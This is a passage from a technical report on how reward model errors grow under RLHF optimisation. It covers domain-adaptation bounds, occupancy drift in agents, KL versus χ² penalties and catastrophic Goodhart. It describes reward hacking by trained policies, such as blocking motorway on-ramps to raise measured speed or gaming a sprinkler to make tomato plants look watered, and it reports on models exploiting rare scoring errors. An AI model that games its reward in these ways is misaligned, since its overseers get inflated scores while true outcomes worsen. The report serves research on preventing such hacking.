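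λ can still matter in RLHF, even though people's preferences stay the same while the responses change, because the reward model may be unable to represent those preferences. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives a bound that replaces λ with the difference between the source and target labelling rules, which is zero when preferences stay the same. But the bound can fail if the class doesn't contain the labelling rule. Suppose the class contains only "always no" and "always yes", and a fixed rule answers no on every source input and yes on every target input. For "always no", the source error, the divergence and the difference between labelling rules are all zero, but the target error is 100%.

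Optimisation makes the problem worse because it uses the reward model to select the target distribution. Ben-David and colleagues take both distributions as given. Their inequality still holds for whatever policy training produces, and a developer can estimate that policy's divergence from fresh samples. But a guarantee made before training has to cover the largest sum of divergence and λ among all the policies that optimisation could reach. In the capped length example, a policy that writes 400 words has λ = 0.05 and an error of 0.1, while one that writes 2,000 words has λ = 0.17 and an error of 1.7. The reward model always scores the longer answer higher, so optimisation moves towards the policies with the largest errors.

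### Making the outputs look alike

Zhao and colleagues show that training a model's internal representation to make source and target inputs look the same can make adaptation fail on an easy problem. The bound makes this training look like an obvious remedy because it reduces the divergence measured on the representation to zero.

In their example, source inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and their label switches from 0 to 1 at −0.5. Target inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2, and their label switches from 1 to 0 at 1.5. The rule "label 1 between −0.5 and 1.5" is right everywhere, so λ is zero. Shifting the source up by 1 and the target down by 1 makes the two input distributions identical. But the label 1 now belongs to the upper half of the source and the lower half of the target, so the two error rates of any rule that uses the shifted inputs add up to 1, and a rule that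 is perfect on the source is wrong on the whole target. The same could happen to a reward model if short answers improved with length, long answers got worse with length, and the representation kept only an answer's length relative to its policy's average.

Zhao and colleagues also prove a lower bound that applies to every method of this kind:

error_S + error_T ≥ ½·(J_labels − J_representations)²

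Each J is a Jensen-Shannon distance, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how far apart the source and target distributions are. The bound applies when the label distributions are at least as far apart as the representation distributions. Suppose 50% of the reference policy's responses are good and 90% of the optimised policy's are. If the representations are perfectly aligned, the formula implies that the source and target errors add up to at least 0.07. Simple counting raises this minimum to 0.4, because a classifier whose inputs have the same distribution under both policies must label the same share of responses good under each.

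This is awkward for RLHF, because optimisation is supposed to increase the share of good responses. If the representations match perfectly, the reward model's average score is the same for both policies, so that average can't show any improvement. The model could still rank the new policy's responses against each other. When the inputs are pairs in random order, the first response wins half the time under both policies, so the lower bound is zero.

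In experiments with three datasets of digit images, Zhao and colleagues trained a network to classify source digits while making the source and target domains indistinguishable. Accuracy on the target rose for fewer than ten iterations and then gradually declined, while accuracy on the source kept improving. A developer without target labels would have seen only the improvement on the source.

### Feature coverage for linear rewards

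The first length calculation carries over to any reward that is a weighted sum of features, r(x, y) = θ·φ(x, y), where φ lists the features of a response and θ their weights. Let φ̄ be the average feature vector under the optimised policy. If both r̂ and r* have this form, then

|E_π[e]| ≤ √(C_φ·ε²), with C_φ = max over v of (v·φ̄)² / E_ref[(v·φ)²]

where v runs over all possible errors in the weights. C_φ never exceeds C, and it can be far smaller. In the length example it is 9²/(13/3), or 18.7, while C is infinite. But if one feature counts emojis, no training response contains any and the new policy uses them, C_φ is infinite as well. New responses are safe when they combine familiar features in new amounts, and unsafe when they have features that the data never varied.

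Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, use a related condition for new prompts. They measure how features vary among the responses to each of n training prompts, and average this variation over the prompts. Their feature coverage assumption is that the features of every response to any prompt lie in the directions where this average shows some variation, apart from a remainder that shrinks at least as fast as 1/n. Under this assumption, the regret of the optimised policy, measured on reward minus the KL penalty, shrinks like 1/√n up to logarithmic factors. Simulations with 24 and 32 features agreed with this rate.

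The result does not bound reward model error, because Li and colleagues assume true rewards are available on the training prompts. One constant in their regret bound grows when features vary little along some covered direction. Features have bounded length, so with k covered directions, the one with the least variation has at most 1/k of the total allowed. The constant therefore grows at least in proportion to k, although they describe the bound as dimension-free.

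### Few applications to reward models

Few papers apply this theory directly to reward models. *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (2026) treats preference training as domain adaptation, with labelled preferences in one domain and unlabelled prompts and responses in another. *MetaRM* (2024) uses meta-learning to help a reward model keep distinguishing between responses as the policy changes. However, a reward model can distinguish clearly between two responses and still rank them wrongly.

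The closest application is DIAL, from Wu and Choudhury's *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025). It trains a language model with two outputs. One is a reward fitted to labelled source preferences. The other is a critic that estimates the Wasserstein distance between source and target representations, which is the least average distance probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. The language model learns to make this distance small. They tested DIAL with a two-billion-parameter model on four kinds of transfer. The figures below are accuracies averaged over the test sets, except in the last row, which gives the rank correlation with human scores.

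| Transfer | Source labels only | DIAL | Target labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Korean, Thai and Chinese | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Formal to noisy text | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| 10 labelled examples to the full dataset | 0.84 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Short argument fragments to full essays | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.86 |

DIAL did as well as target labels when only the language changed, but it closed only about a seventh of the gap when the task became harder.

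Wu and Choudhury also state a bound with no λ. If the reward model's score changes by at most K per unit of distance, they bound the target error by the source error plus K/2 times the Wasserstein distance. The theorem as stated lacks a necessary condition on the true reward. Suppose longer essays are better up to a strict limit of 300 words, and the reward model adds 2 points per hundred words. In the source, every pair has one essay of 100 words and one of 300. In the target, the longer essay has 301. The error here is the probability that the reward model's scores assign to the wrong choice. It rises from 0.02 to 0.98, while the bound rises by only 0.005.

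Wu and Choudhury also tested adaptation to the shift that optimisation itself causes. After each round of reinforcement learning, they sampled responses from the current policy and used them as unlabelled target data to adapt the reward model before the next round. The policy's true reward rose faster than with a fixed reward model, and the policy also did better on held-out prompts. The task was to decide whether to answer or refuse questions that might be harmful, so each response was either right or wrong and the policy had little room to find new ways of earning a high score. They also warn that a model may align the two domains through a shortcut, without transferring the concept that matters. In a toy task of finding the odd one out, the source examples have a vegetable among fruits and the target examples have a fruit among vegetables. A model could match source vegetables with target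 fruits and still learn the rule "not fruit", which fails on the target.

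## What changes when actions lead to states nobody labelled?

So far, this report has considered policies that write one response and stop. An agent that steers a car or edits files acts many times, and each action affects the situation it faces next. Over enough steps, even a slight change in its choices can lead it to situations that annotators never saw.

### The share of time spent in each state

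Theorists usually model such problems as Markov decision processes. At each step, the agent is in a state s and takes an action a. The state and action determine its reward and the probabilities of the next state. A reward t steps ahead counts γ^t times as much as an immediate one, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. The reward model r̂(s, a) here scores state-action pairs.

A policy's occupancy measure is the discounted share of time it spends in each pair:

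μ_π(s, a) = (1 − γ) · Σ γ^t · P(s_t = s and a_t = a)

where the sum runs over all steps from t = 0, and the factor 1 − γ makes the shares add up to 1. The policy's return is its expected discounted sum of rewards. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, write it as the average reward under this distribution, divided by 1 − γ. The identity holds for both r̂ and r*, so subtracting gives

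predicted return − true return = E_μ[r̂ − r*] / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.99, an average error of 0.01 per step becomes an error of 1 in the return.

The one-step bound extends to this case if we replace response probabilities with occupancies. The error in the return is at most √(C·ε²)/(1 − γ), where ε² is the reward model's mean squared error over the reference policy's occupancy and C is the mean squared ratio of the optimised policy's occupancy to the reference policy's. But a developer can't calculate the occupancies from the action probabilities alone, because they also depend on how the environment reacts.

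### How small changes add up

Suppose part of an environment is unlabelled. At each of 100 steps, the reference policy enters it with probability 0.0001 and the optimised policy with probability 0.01. The KL divergence per step is

0.01 · ln(0.01/0.0001) + 0.99 · ln(0.99/0.9999) ≈ 0.036 nats

which looks harmless. But the chance of entering at some point rises from 1 − 0.9999^100, about 1%, to 1 − 0.99^100, about 63%. A developer who labels 50 runs of the reference policy has a 61% chance of seeing none that enters.

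If the task instead goes on indefinitely with γ = 0.99, and neither policy can leave the region once inside, the discounted share of time spent there is 1% under the reference policy and 50% under the optimised policy. A reward model that overrates every step in the region by 1 and is right elsewhere then overstates the reference policy's return by 1 and the optimised policy's by about 50. The χ² divergence between the action probabilities is at most 0.98 in any state, while the divergence between the occupancies is about 25.

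Achiam and colleagues limit this drift by proving that the total variation distance between any two policies' state occupancies is at most γ/(1 − γ) times the average distance between their action probabilities over the states the reference policy visits. If both policies start from the same mix of states, one step separates them by at most that average. Each later step can carry the separation forward, discounted by another factor of γ, and γ + γ² + γ³ + … sums to γ/(1 − γ).

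In the example, the average distance is 0.0098, so the bound is 0.97, about twice the actual drift of 0.49. Drift can't exceed 1, so the bound is useless once it passes 1, which happens when action probabilities differ by slightly more than 1% on average. *SAT* (2026), which trains teams of language-model agents, also states the bound in terms of the largest KL divergence in any state. That version gives 13 in this example.

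### Text as a special case

When a language model writes, the state is the text so far and the action is the next token. The per-token ratios multiply, so a ratio of 1.05 at every token becomes 1.05^200, or about 17,000, after 200 tokens.

*Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that text generation is normally undiscounted, which makes 1/(1 − γ) infinite, so the response length T takes its place. If two policies' token probabilities differ by at most δ at every step, the distributions of their texts after t tokens differ by at most tδ. Summing this over a whole response gives about δT²/2. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2025) finds that bounds growing with T² are vacuous for long tasks, and derives tighter ones. *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) limits changes to early tokens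 more strictly, because all later tokens depend on them, and also caps the cumulative change. These methods restrict how far one update moves the policy from its previous version, but many small updates can still take it far from the reference policy.

For chatbots, the usual KL penalty does take account of drift. *Correlated Proxies* proves that if the whole response counts as one action, action and occupancy divergences are identical. If each token is an action, the KL divergence between occupancies equals the discounted sum of the KL divergences at each token. (Whether KL reacts strongly enough to rare, large errors is a separate question.)

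*Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that when an agent uses tools, appending a token has a deterministic result within a turn, but once the turn ends the environment responds. If the state includes the full history, the KL result still holds, because the environment's probabilities are the same under both policies and cancel in the ratio. However, two different histories may leave a file system in the same condition. A penalty on actions is as large for this harmless difference as for an equally large change that leads to a state nobody has labelled.

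### Reward hacking and occupancy penalties

*Correlated Proxies* defines reward hacking relative to the reference policy. The reward model must correlate positively with true reward over the state-action pairs that the reference policy visits. Hacking occurs when a policy optimised for that reward model earns less true reward than the reference policy. The correlation requirement excludes reward functions that were bad from the start, such as the true reward with its sign reversed. The definition also excludes a policy that exploits large errors but still earns more true reward than a poor reference policy.

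The paper's lower bound on true improvement, which the second section gave for a general C, holds with C computed from occupancies. It suggests choosing the policy that maximises

average r̂ per step − σ · √(1 − r²) · √(C − 1)

where σ is the standard deviation of r̂ under the reference policy and r is the correlation. A weak correlation limits what the bound can promise. With C = 2, it can never guarantee a gain of more than 0.63 standard deviations when r = 0.9, or 0.15 when r = 0.3.

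Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, instead find the worst true reward that is consistent with the correlation. If g is the predicted gain in standard deviations, their bound is

true gain ≥ r·g − √(1 − r²) · √(C − 1 − g²)

With r = 0.9, C = 2 and g = 0.8, the newer bound guarantees a gain of 0.46, compared with 0.40 from the earlier bound. Both bounds become positive at the same value of g, so the newer one guarantees larger gains but doesn't guarantee a gain in any additional cases.

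No penalty on action probabilities can guarantee an improvement in every environment. *Correlated Proxies* proves this with an example in which an agent can move from a good state to a bad one but can't return, and the reward model scores the bad state higher. Suppose γ = 0.999, r = 0.5, and the probability of leaving the good state is 0.001 per step under the reference policy and 0.002 under the optimised policy. The KL divergence in the good state is less than 0.0004 nats, but the share of time spent in the bad state rises from 12.5% to 16.7%. As γ approaches 1, the change in action probabilities approaches zero while the change in occupancy stays about the same. The environment in the proof is constructed after the penalty is fixed, so a penalty tuned to a known horizon might still work.

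The paper compares the penalties in four simulated environments. The traffic reward model rewards high average speed, which an agent can raise by blocking motorway on-ramps, while the true reward depends on commuting time. The pandemic reward model leaves out any political damage from decisions, and the insulin-dosing reward model gives more weight to the cost of insulin than to the patient's health. The fourth environment is a small gridworld where a robot can stand in a sprinkler that makes every tomato plant look watered. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, with each method at its best penalty strength.

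| Method | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Insulin (thousands) | Gridworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 |
| No penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 |
| KL on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 |
| χ² on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 6.24 |
| χ² on state occupancy | −2.18 | −10.68 | −54.7 | 9.07 |
| χ² on state-action occupancy | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 |
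| Trained on true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.54 |

The insulin task shows the advantage of occupancy penalties most clearly. A policy that usually gives slightly less insulin stays close to the reference policy in its actions, but its patients' glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. Penalising actions produced no improvement over the reference policy, while penalising state-action occupancy closed 86% of the gap to training on the true reward. The same penalty closed only 11% of the gap in the pandemic task. In the traffic task, penalising state occupancy alone did much worse than penalising actions, so the results depend on what the occupancy measure includes. The experimenters chose each penalty's strength using the true reward, which a developer normally couldn't do.

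Occupancy penalties can still fail when a hack stays closer to the reference policy than real improvement does. In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) compared three policies in each of four gridworlds: a pretrained reference policy, one that hacks the reward and one trained on the true reward. They checked whether any penalty strength would rank the policy trained on the true reward first. In a game of collecting diamonds and avoiding rocks, no strength did so in any of ten runs, with either KL or the square root of χ². In a tomato-watering task, the square root of χ² worked in three of ten runs for policies that sometimes act at random, and in none for policies that choose actions by a smoother rule. A very strong penalty would still prevent hacking, but only by keeping the agent close to the reference policy.

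### Estimating occupancy ratios

No simple formula gives μ_π in a realistic environment, so an occupancy penalty needs an estimate of the ratio between the two occupancies. *Correlated Proxies* trains a classifier to tell the two policies' state-action pairs apart and converts its output into a ratio. This requires running the new policy, which may be expensive or dangerous. A developer with only logged data could weight each run by the product of its action ratios, but the variance can grow exponentially with the length of the run. *DualDICE* (Nachum, Chow and colleagues, 2019) calls this the curse of horizon.

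DICE methods (short for distribution correction estimation) avoid these products by using a balance equation. Any time a policy spends in a state-action pair must come either from starting there or from moving there. Lim and Yoo (2026), in *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Massive Parallelism*, write this as

μ_π(s′, a′) = (1 − γ) · P₀(s′) · π(a′|s′) + γ · π(a′|s′) · Σ μ_π(s, a) · P(s′|s, a)

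where P₀ gives the probabilities of starting states and the sum runs over all previous pairs. In the example with γ = 0.99, the share of time d that the optimised policy spends outside the unlabelled region satisfies d = 0.01 + 0.99 · 0.99 · d, so d is 0.50. Replacing μ_π with w·μ_data, where μ_data is the distribution of the logged pairs, leaves the ratio w as the only unknown. Logged transitions then supply samples for the sum.

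DualDICE solves for w without knowing which policy produced the data. It starts from the fact that ½mx² − nx is smallest at x = n/m. If m is a pair's share of the data and n is its share under the new policy, the best x is the density ratio. Over all pairs, the function to minimise is therefore

½ · E_data[x²] − E_π[x]

Averages over the new policy's occupancy are unavailable, so Nachum and colleagues write x(s, a) as ν(s, a) − γ·E[ν(s′, a′)], with the next action a′ drawn from the new policy. Successive terms along a run then cancel, leaving E_π[x] = (1 − γ)·E[ν(s₀, a₀)], which needs only starting states and the new policy's first actions. Squaring an average over random next states would bias estimates based on single samples, so they add another function to remove the square. At the solution, this function equals w.

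The method assumes that the data include every pair the new policy visits and that w is bounded. Where there are no data, w is undefined. *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (Asadulaev, Bobrin and colleagues, 2026) sets it to zero there to prevent extrapolation, but the estimate of return then omits those states. In the running example, if the logged data included no states from the unlabelled region, the estimate would omit half of the optimised policy's time.

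Large ratios can cause errors even where some data exist. To keep training stable, Lim and Yoo clip their learned weights to a fixed range and rescale them to average 1. The true ratio in the unlabelled region is about 51, so with a cap of 10, the estimated share of time there would be 16% instead of 50%, even after rescaling. Estimators of this kind also test their equations only against a limited class of functions. Biswas, Li and Zhu (2026) warn in *Offline Policy Evaluation via Mixed Bellman Residuals and Adaptive Critic Representations* that, for a related method, passing such tests doesn't ensure an accurate estimate of a policy's value unless the class is rich enough.

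Classifiers have similar difficulties. Liu, Sun and Zheng found that policies trained with the method from *Correlated Proxies* still visited state-action pairs that the reference policy never did, because the classifier was trained too little. More training greatly reduced these visits. In the pandemic and insulin tasks the classifier flagged no such pairs, but they caution that it may have missed them. The sampling part of their bound on the ratio's error shrinks with the fourth root of the number of samples, so halving it takes 16 times as much data.

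### Evidence from trained agents

There is little direct evidence on language-model agents. *Never Stop Thinking* (2026) trained tool-using agents with a reward for verifiably correct answers and a bonus for thoroughness. After training, the agents averaged 7.4 tool calls, more than the model they had learned from, and the paper recommends capping the bonus to avoid redundant calls. The reward was programmed rather than learned, so the result shows a change in behaviour but doesn't measure a reward model's error in new states.

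Opryshko and colleagues did test learned reward models, in gridworlds and simulated robots. They fitted a reward model to early data that contained no reward hacking, froze it, and kept training the policy against it. In five of seven tasks, the policy did as well on average as one trained on the true reward. The five included all three robot tasks, where the early data came from random actions, so moving far from the training data isn't always harmful. But in a gridworld where a supervisor is sometimes absent, nine of ten runs did worse than the worst run trained on the true reward. In one of the ten runs with a simulated four-legged robot, predicted return rose far above anything achievable while true performance collapsed.

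## Does a KL penalty keep the error small?

A KL penalty guarantees a small error only if large errors are very rare among the reference policy's responses and the optimised policy stays very close to the reference. When large errors are common enough, a policy can inflate its score without limit while its KL divergence stays close to zero. A χ² penalty gives a better guarantee because χ² appears in the error bound, but it also blocks some real improvements.

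KL is nonetheless the most popular regulariser in RLHF, according to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). Lambert adds that many alternatives have appeared in one line of research but were not used in its next generation of models.

### The policy that the penalty produces

For a given prompt, the objective is E_π[r̂] − β·KL(π‖π_ref), and the policy that maximises it is

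π_β(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r̂(x, y)/β) / Z(x), with Z(x) = E_ref[exp(r̂(x, y)/β)]

Each response's old probability is multiplied by an exponential of its score, and dividing by Z makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives r̂ = β·ln(π_β/π_ref) + β·ln Z. Substituting this into the objective shows that, for any policy π,

E_π[r̂] − β·KL(π‖π_ref) = β·ln Z − β·KL(π‖π_β)

The first term on the right is the same for every policy, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the best choice is π = π_β.

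The exponential makes the policy very sensitive to β. In the two-response example from the second section, the reward model correctly scores the ordinary response A at 0.5 but scores the rare, worthless response B at 1. The best policy produces B 13% of the time with β = 0.1 and 96% of the time with β = 0.05.

### A guarantee for small movements

The same identity limits how much the average of any function can rise. Setting β = 1, replacing r̂ with a function f and dropping the last term gives the Donsker-Varadhan inequality:

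E_π[f] ≤ KL(π‖π_ref) + ln E_ref[exp(f)]

To apply it to the reward model's error e, let f = λ·(e − E_ref[e]) for some positive number λ. Suppose the errors are sub-Gaussian with scale σ, which means that

ln E_ref[exp(λ·(e − E_ref[e]))] ≤ λ²σ²/2 for every λ

A normal distribution with standard deviation σ satisfies this with equality, and errors confined to a range of width D satisfy it with σ = D/2. Dividing the inequality by λ gives

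E_π[e] − E_ref[e] ≤ KL/λ + λσ²/2

The right-hand side is smallest at λ = √(2·KL)/σ, so

E_π[e] − E_ref[e] ≤ σ·√(2·KL)

*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) applies this inequality to the reward. If the reward is σ-sub-Gaussian under the reference policy, no training algorithm can raise its average by more than σ·√(2·KL).

If the errors lie in a range of width 1, then σ = 0.5 and a divergence of 0.02 nats allows the average error to rise by at most 0.1. But if true reward also runs from 0 to 1, the same inequality limits the rise in average true reward to 0.1. A developer can get a divergence this small by stopping training early, and experiments suggest that the penalty does little more than early stopping does. A policy that always gives B has a KL divergence of ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats. The bound is then 1.86, which is useless because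 the average error can't rise by more than 1 anyway.

An accurate reward model doesn't necessarily have a small σ. In the two-response example, the error has a standard deviation of only 0.03, but the smallest σ that satisfies the sub-Gaussian condition is about 0.27, because the exponential gives heavy weight to the rare, large error. With σ = 0.27, the bound for a policy that always gives B is 0.999, almost exactly the actual rise. Using the standard deviation instead would give 0.12. A developer with labels from the reference policy can estimate typical errors, but σ depends on errors that may be too rare to appear in the sample.

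### Unlimited reward for almost no KL

A KL penalty cannot guarantee a small error without a condition on rare errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if a reward model's scores are heavy-tailed under the reference policy, then for any target score and any positive limit on KL divergence from the reference policy, some policy exceeds the target while staying within the limit. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t shrinks more slowly than any exponential, meaning that e^(at)·P(X > t) goes to infinity for every a > 0.

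The proof picks a threshold, makes scores above it more likely, and leaves relative probabilities on each side of it unchanged. Suppose P(X > t) = t⁻² for t above 1. One response in 100 million then scores above 10,000, and such responses average 20,000. If a new policy gives them with probability 0.001, its average score rises by about 20. The divergence is

0.001 · ln(0.001/10⁻⁸) + 0.999 · ln(0.999/(1 − 10⁻⁸)) ≈ 0.01 nats

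Moving the threshold to 1,000,000 and keeping the probability at 0.001 increases the gain to about 2,000, while the divergence only doubles to 0.02 nats.

Raising the probability of scores above t to a small value p adds roughly p·ln(1/P(X > t)) nats of KL divergence and at least about p·t in reward. With an exponential tail, the logarithm grows in proportion to t, so the reward gained per nat is limited. With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so a high enough t makes the reward gained per nat arbitrarily large.

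The gain in score need not improve true reward. Kwa and colleagues show that if true reward is light-tailed, its average under the optimised policy must approach its average under the reference policy as the KL divergence approaches zero. Nearly all of the gain in score is then error. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

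The result also holds for language models that write one token at a time. The reward depends only on the finished text, so one can reweight whole texts by their scores and then compute the next-token probabilities that produce the reweighted distribution. With heavy-tailed scores, Z is also infinite for every β, so the penalised objective has no maximum and the formula for π_β does not apply.

Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that a model with a limited context can only read finitely many texts, so its scores are bounded and can't be heavy-tailed in the strict sense. They count a distribution as effectively heavy-tailed if it reaches large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution fits it well. A bound on the scores only helps if it is low. In the example, capping scores at 20,000 would reduce the gain from 20 to 15, and the Donsker-Varadhan bound, with σ = 10,000, would still allow a rise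 of about 1,450.

The other caveat is that these policies exist, but training may not produce them. They aren't unique optima, and with a fixed β, training might instead increase both reward and KL divergence, perhaps improving true reward too. Kwa and colleagues expect worse results when developers cap the KL divergence or keep adjusting β to hold it at a target. Once most of the score comes from rare, extreme responses, a policy with a fixed limit on KL divergence can raise its score more by making those responses more extreme than by keeping its ordinary responses good.

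### Light tails are not enough

Kwa and colleagues also prove a positive result for a score that is the sum of true reward V and an error X. Suppose V and X are light-tailed and independent under the reference policy, V is unbounded, and the score is continuously distributed. Then the average true reward of the best policy goes to infinity as β goes to zero.

Independence is what makes this work. The exponential weight splits into exp(V/β)·exp(X/β), so the optimised policy treats V exactly as it would if the error didn't exist. If V and X are independent normal variables with equal variances, half of the predicted gain is real at every β. (The limit β → 0 needs tails thinner than every exponential, as normal ones are. If the tails are exponential, Z becomes infinite once β is small enough.)

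Independence is a strong assumption, and Kwa and colleagues say that it seems to fail in practice. They also show that an error that averages zero at every level of true reward is not enough. In their example, V is a standard normal variable. The error has a standard deviation of 2 when V lies between −1 and 1, and is zero otherwise. The highest scores then come mostly from mediocre responses with large errors, and strong optimisation can't push the average true reward above 1. (The paper gives a limit of 0 when one selects all scores above a rising threshold. The limit is actually 1, because among responses with −1 ≤ V ≤ 1, those near V = 1 need the smallest error to pass.)

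The two-response example has no heavy tail either, since all its rewards lie between 0 and 1. The KL-penalised policy fails there because the large error is on the worst response.

### The tails of real reward models

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, an OpenAssistant model based on Pythia 1.4B and the larger Starling 7B-alpha. Both models scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens, and Starling also scored 16,000 shorter texts written by Llama 7B-chat. The Pythia model's scores on random tokens were approximately normally distributed, as were Starling's scores on the Llama texts. The distribution of Starling's scores on random tokens was ambiguous.

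Random samples reveal little about scores that occur once in a billion responses, so the researchers also searched for token sequences that Starling would score highly. The best one they found was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would add 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by less than 0.03. In the theorem, by contrast, a policy can raise its score greatly with very little KL divergence. But the search covered only a tiny part of more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences, and light-tailed scores suggest but do not prove that the errors are light-tailed.

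Reward models with light tails can therefore still lead to overoptimisation. Kwa and colleagues think this probably happens because errors depend on true reward. They conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why RLHF has worked as well as it has.

More recently, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, also report that widely used open reward models often appear roughly light-tailed on familiar prompts. Their results were less reassuring when they trained a small language model to exploit an eight-billion-parameter reward model by feeding it token sequences directly, including ones that make no sense as text. With a KL penalty, the scores developed a heavier upper tail than a normal distribution. The targeted model's score kept rising, while the score from a separate reward model rose and then fell.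 However, the theorems concern tails under the reference policy, and a heavy tail that appears during training doesn't show that the reference policy's scores had one.

### Why χ² matches the error bound

By the change-of-measure bound, a policy's average error is at most √(C·ε²). The geometric mean of two non-negative numbers is at most their ordinary mean, so for any β > 0,

√(C·ε²) ≤ (β/2)·C + ε²/(2β)

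Writing J for average true reward and Ĵ for average score as before, every policy therefore satisfies

J(π) ≥ Ĵ(π) − (β/2)·C(π) − ε²/(2β)

The last term is the same for all policies. Since C = 1 + χ², maximising the score minus (β/2)·χ² is the same as maximising this lower bound on true reward. Compare the resulting policy with any policy π_c. Its penalised score is at least as high as that of π_c, and the reward model underrates π_c by at most √(C(π_c)·ε²), so

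regret ≤ √(C(π_c)·ε²) + (β/2)·C(π_c) + ε²/(2β)

The bound no longer depends on the optimised policy's own coverage coefficient, which nobody can know in advance. Choosing β = ε/√C(π_c) makes the right-hand side 2·√(C(π_c)·ε²), which is only eight times the lower bound that holds for every algorithm.

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) proves a guarantee of this kind for training on preference data. Huang and colleagues, whose lower bound appeared in the second section, proved one for a reward model that is already fixed. The ideal β depends on both ε and C(π_c), and Huang, Zhan and colleagues say it is unclear how to choose β from data.

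One can try the same argument with KL. Donsker-Varadhan gives

E_π[e] ≤ β·KL + β·ln E_ref[exp(e/β)]

but the last term depends on an exponential average of the errors, which ε² doesn't control. In the two-response example with β = 0.05, this bound allows an error of 0.65 even for a policy that hasn't moved at all. The χ² version allows 0.035, and the actual error is 0.001.

The χ²-penalised policy also has a simple formula:

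π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · max(0, (r̂(x, y) − λ(x))/β)

where λ(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The density ratio rises in a straight line with the score, and responses that score below λ get no probability at all. With scores between 0 and 1 and β = 0.05, no response can become more than 21 times as likely. Under a KL penalty the limit is e²⁰, or about 485 million. For small movements KL is approximately χ²/2, so the two penalties start out equally strong at the same β, but the χ²-penalised policy gives B only 1.1% of the time, compared with 96% for KL.

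*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* illustrates the difference with four responses. The reference policy gives a decent answer worth 0.5 half the time and a bad answer worth 0 almost as often. The other two answers are rare, one worth 1 and one worth 0. If we use 10,000 labelled pairs, each rare answer has a probability of 0.00005. There is a 14% chance that neither appears in the labels, in which case the reward model may swap their scores. The table shows the resulting regret relative to always giving the decent answer, calculated from the two formulas.

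| β | KL penalty | χ² penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 0.25 | 0.060 | 0.0001 |
| 0.11 | 0.010 | 0.0002 |
| 0.05 | 0.34 | 0.0003 |
| 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.0013 |

With a large β, both policies still give the bad answer too often. As β falls, the KL-penalised policy improves, but it soon switches to the overrated rare answer. It does well only near β = 0.11, and the best value depends on how rare the misjudged answers are. The paper also gives a more complex example in which no β works for the KL penalty.

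A χ² penalty doesn't protect against every heavy tail. If the errors follow the t⁻² distribution, their mean square is infinite and so is √(C·ε²). With t⁻³, the mean square is finite, so a fixed χ² budget limits the average error, while a fixed KL budget still doesn't. Zhang and colleagues prove similar limits for Rényi divergences, a family that includes ln C, when tails shrink like exp(−t^θ) for some positive θ.

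They also trained a language model on scores they had made heavy-tailed by raising them to the sixth, eighth or tenth power. With a KL penalty, the score from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed, whereas with Rényi penalties it typically rose and levelled off. But they set β = 1 throughout, and the Rényi divergences they used are never smaller than KL, so the Rényi penalties were at least as large for any given policy. Their advantage may come partly from this difference in size.

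### What the stricter penalty gives up

If B really were worth 1, the KL-penalised policy would earn an average reward of 0.98 at β = 0.05, and the χ²-penalised policy only 0.51. The χ²-penalised policy would need a β of about 0.001 to give B half the time.

The problem gets worse as good responses get rarer. If the policy always gives a response that the reference policy produces once in a million times, C is 1,000,000. At β = 0.05, the χ² penalty is then about 25,000, which no reward between 0 and 1 could offset. The KL penalty is 0.05·ln 1,000,000, or 0.69, which a large improvement could outweigh. Long texts easily reach such ratios, so a χ² penalty may rule out a better style of answer because the reference policy rarely wrote that way.

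It can also penalise changes that hardly matter. For example, the change from the second section, which raises a response's probability from 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻⁶, adds 25 to the penalty at β = 0.05.

Huang and colleagues caution that their χ²-based method may be too conservative when the reward model already underrates responses. They tested it on school maths answers from Mistral 7B and compared it with picking the highest-scoring of 8,192 answers. With the weakest of four reward models, picking the top answer lowered accuracy by 12% relative to the reference policy, while the χ² method raised it by 4%. With ARMO-RM, the largest of the four, picking the top answer raised accuracy by 64% and the χ² method raised it by 53%.

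A KL penalty can be too strict. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) reports experiments in which the penalty greatly improved policies trained on an ordinary reward model. But when the reward model gave deliberately cautious scores, policies did better without the penalty, because the penalty excluded good policies far from the reference policy.

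## How many samples can best-of-n draw before errors dominate?

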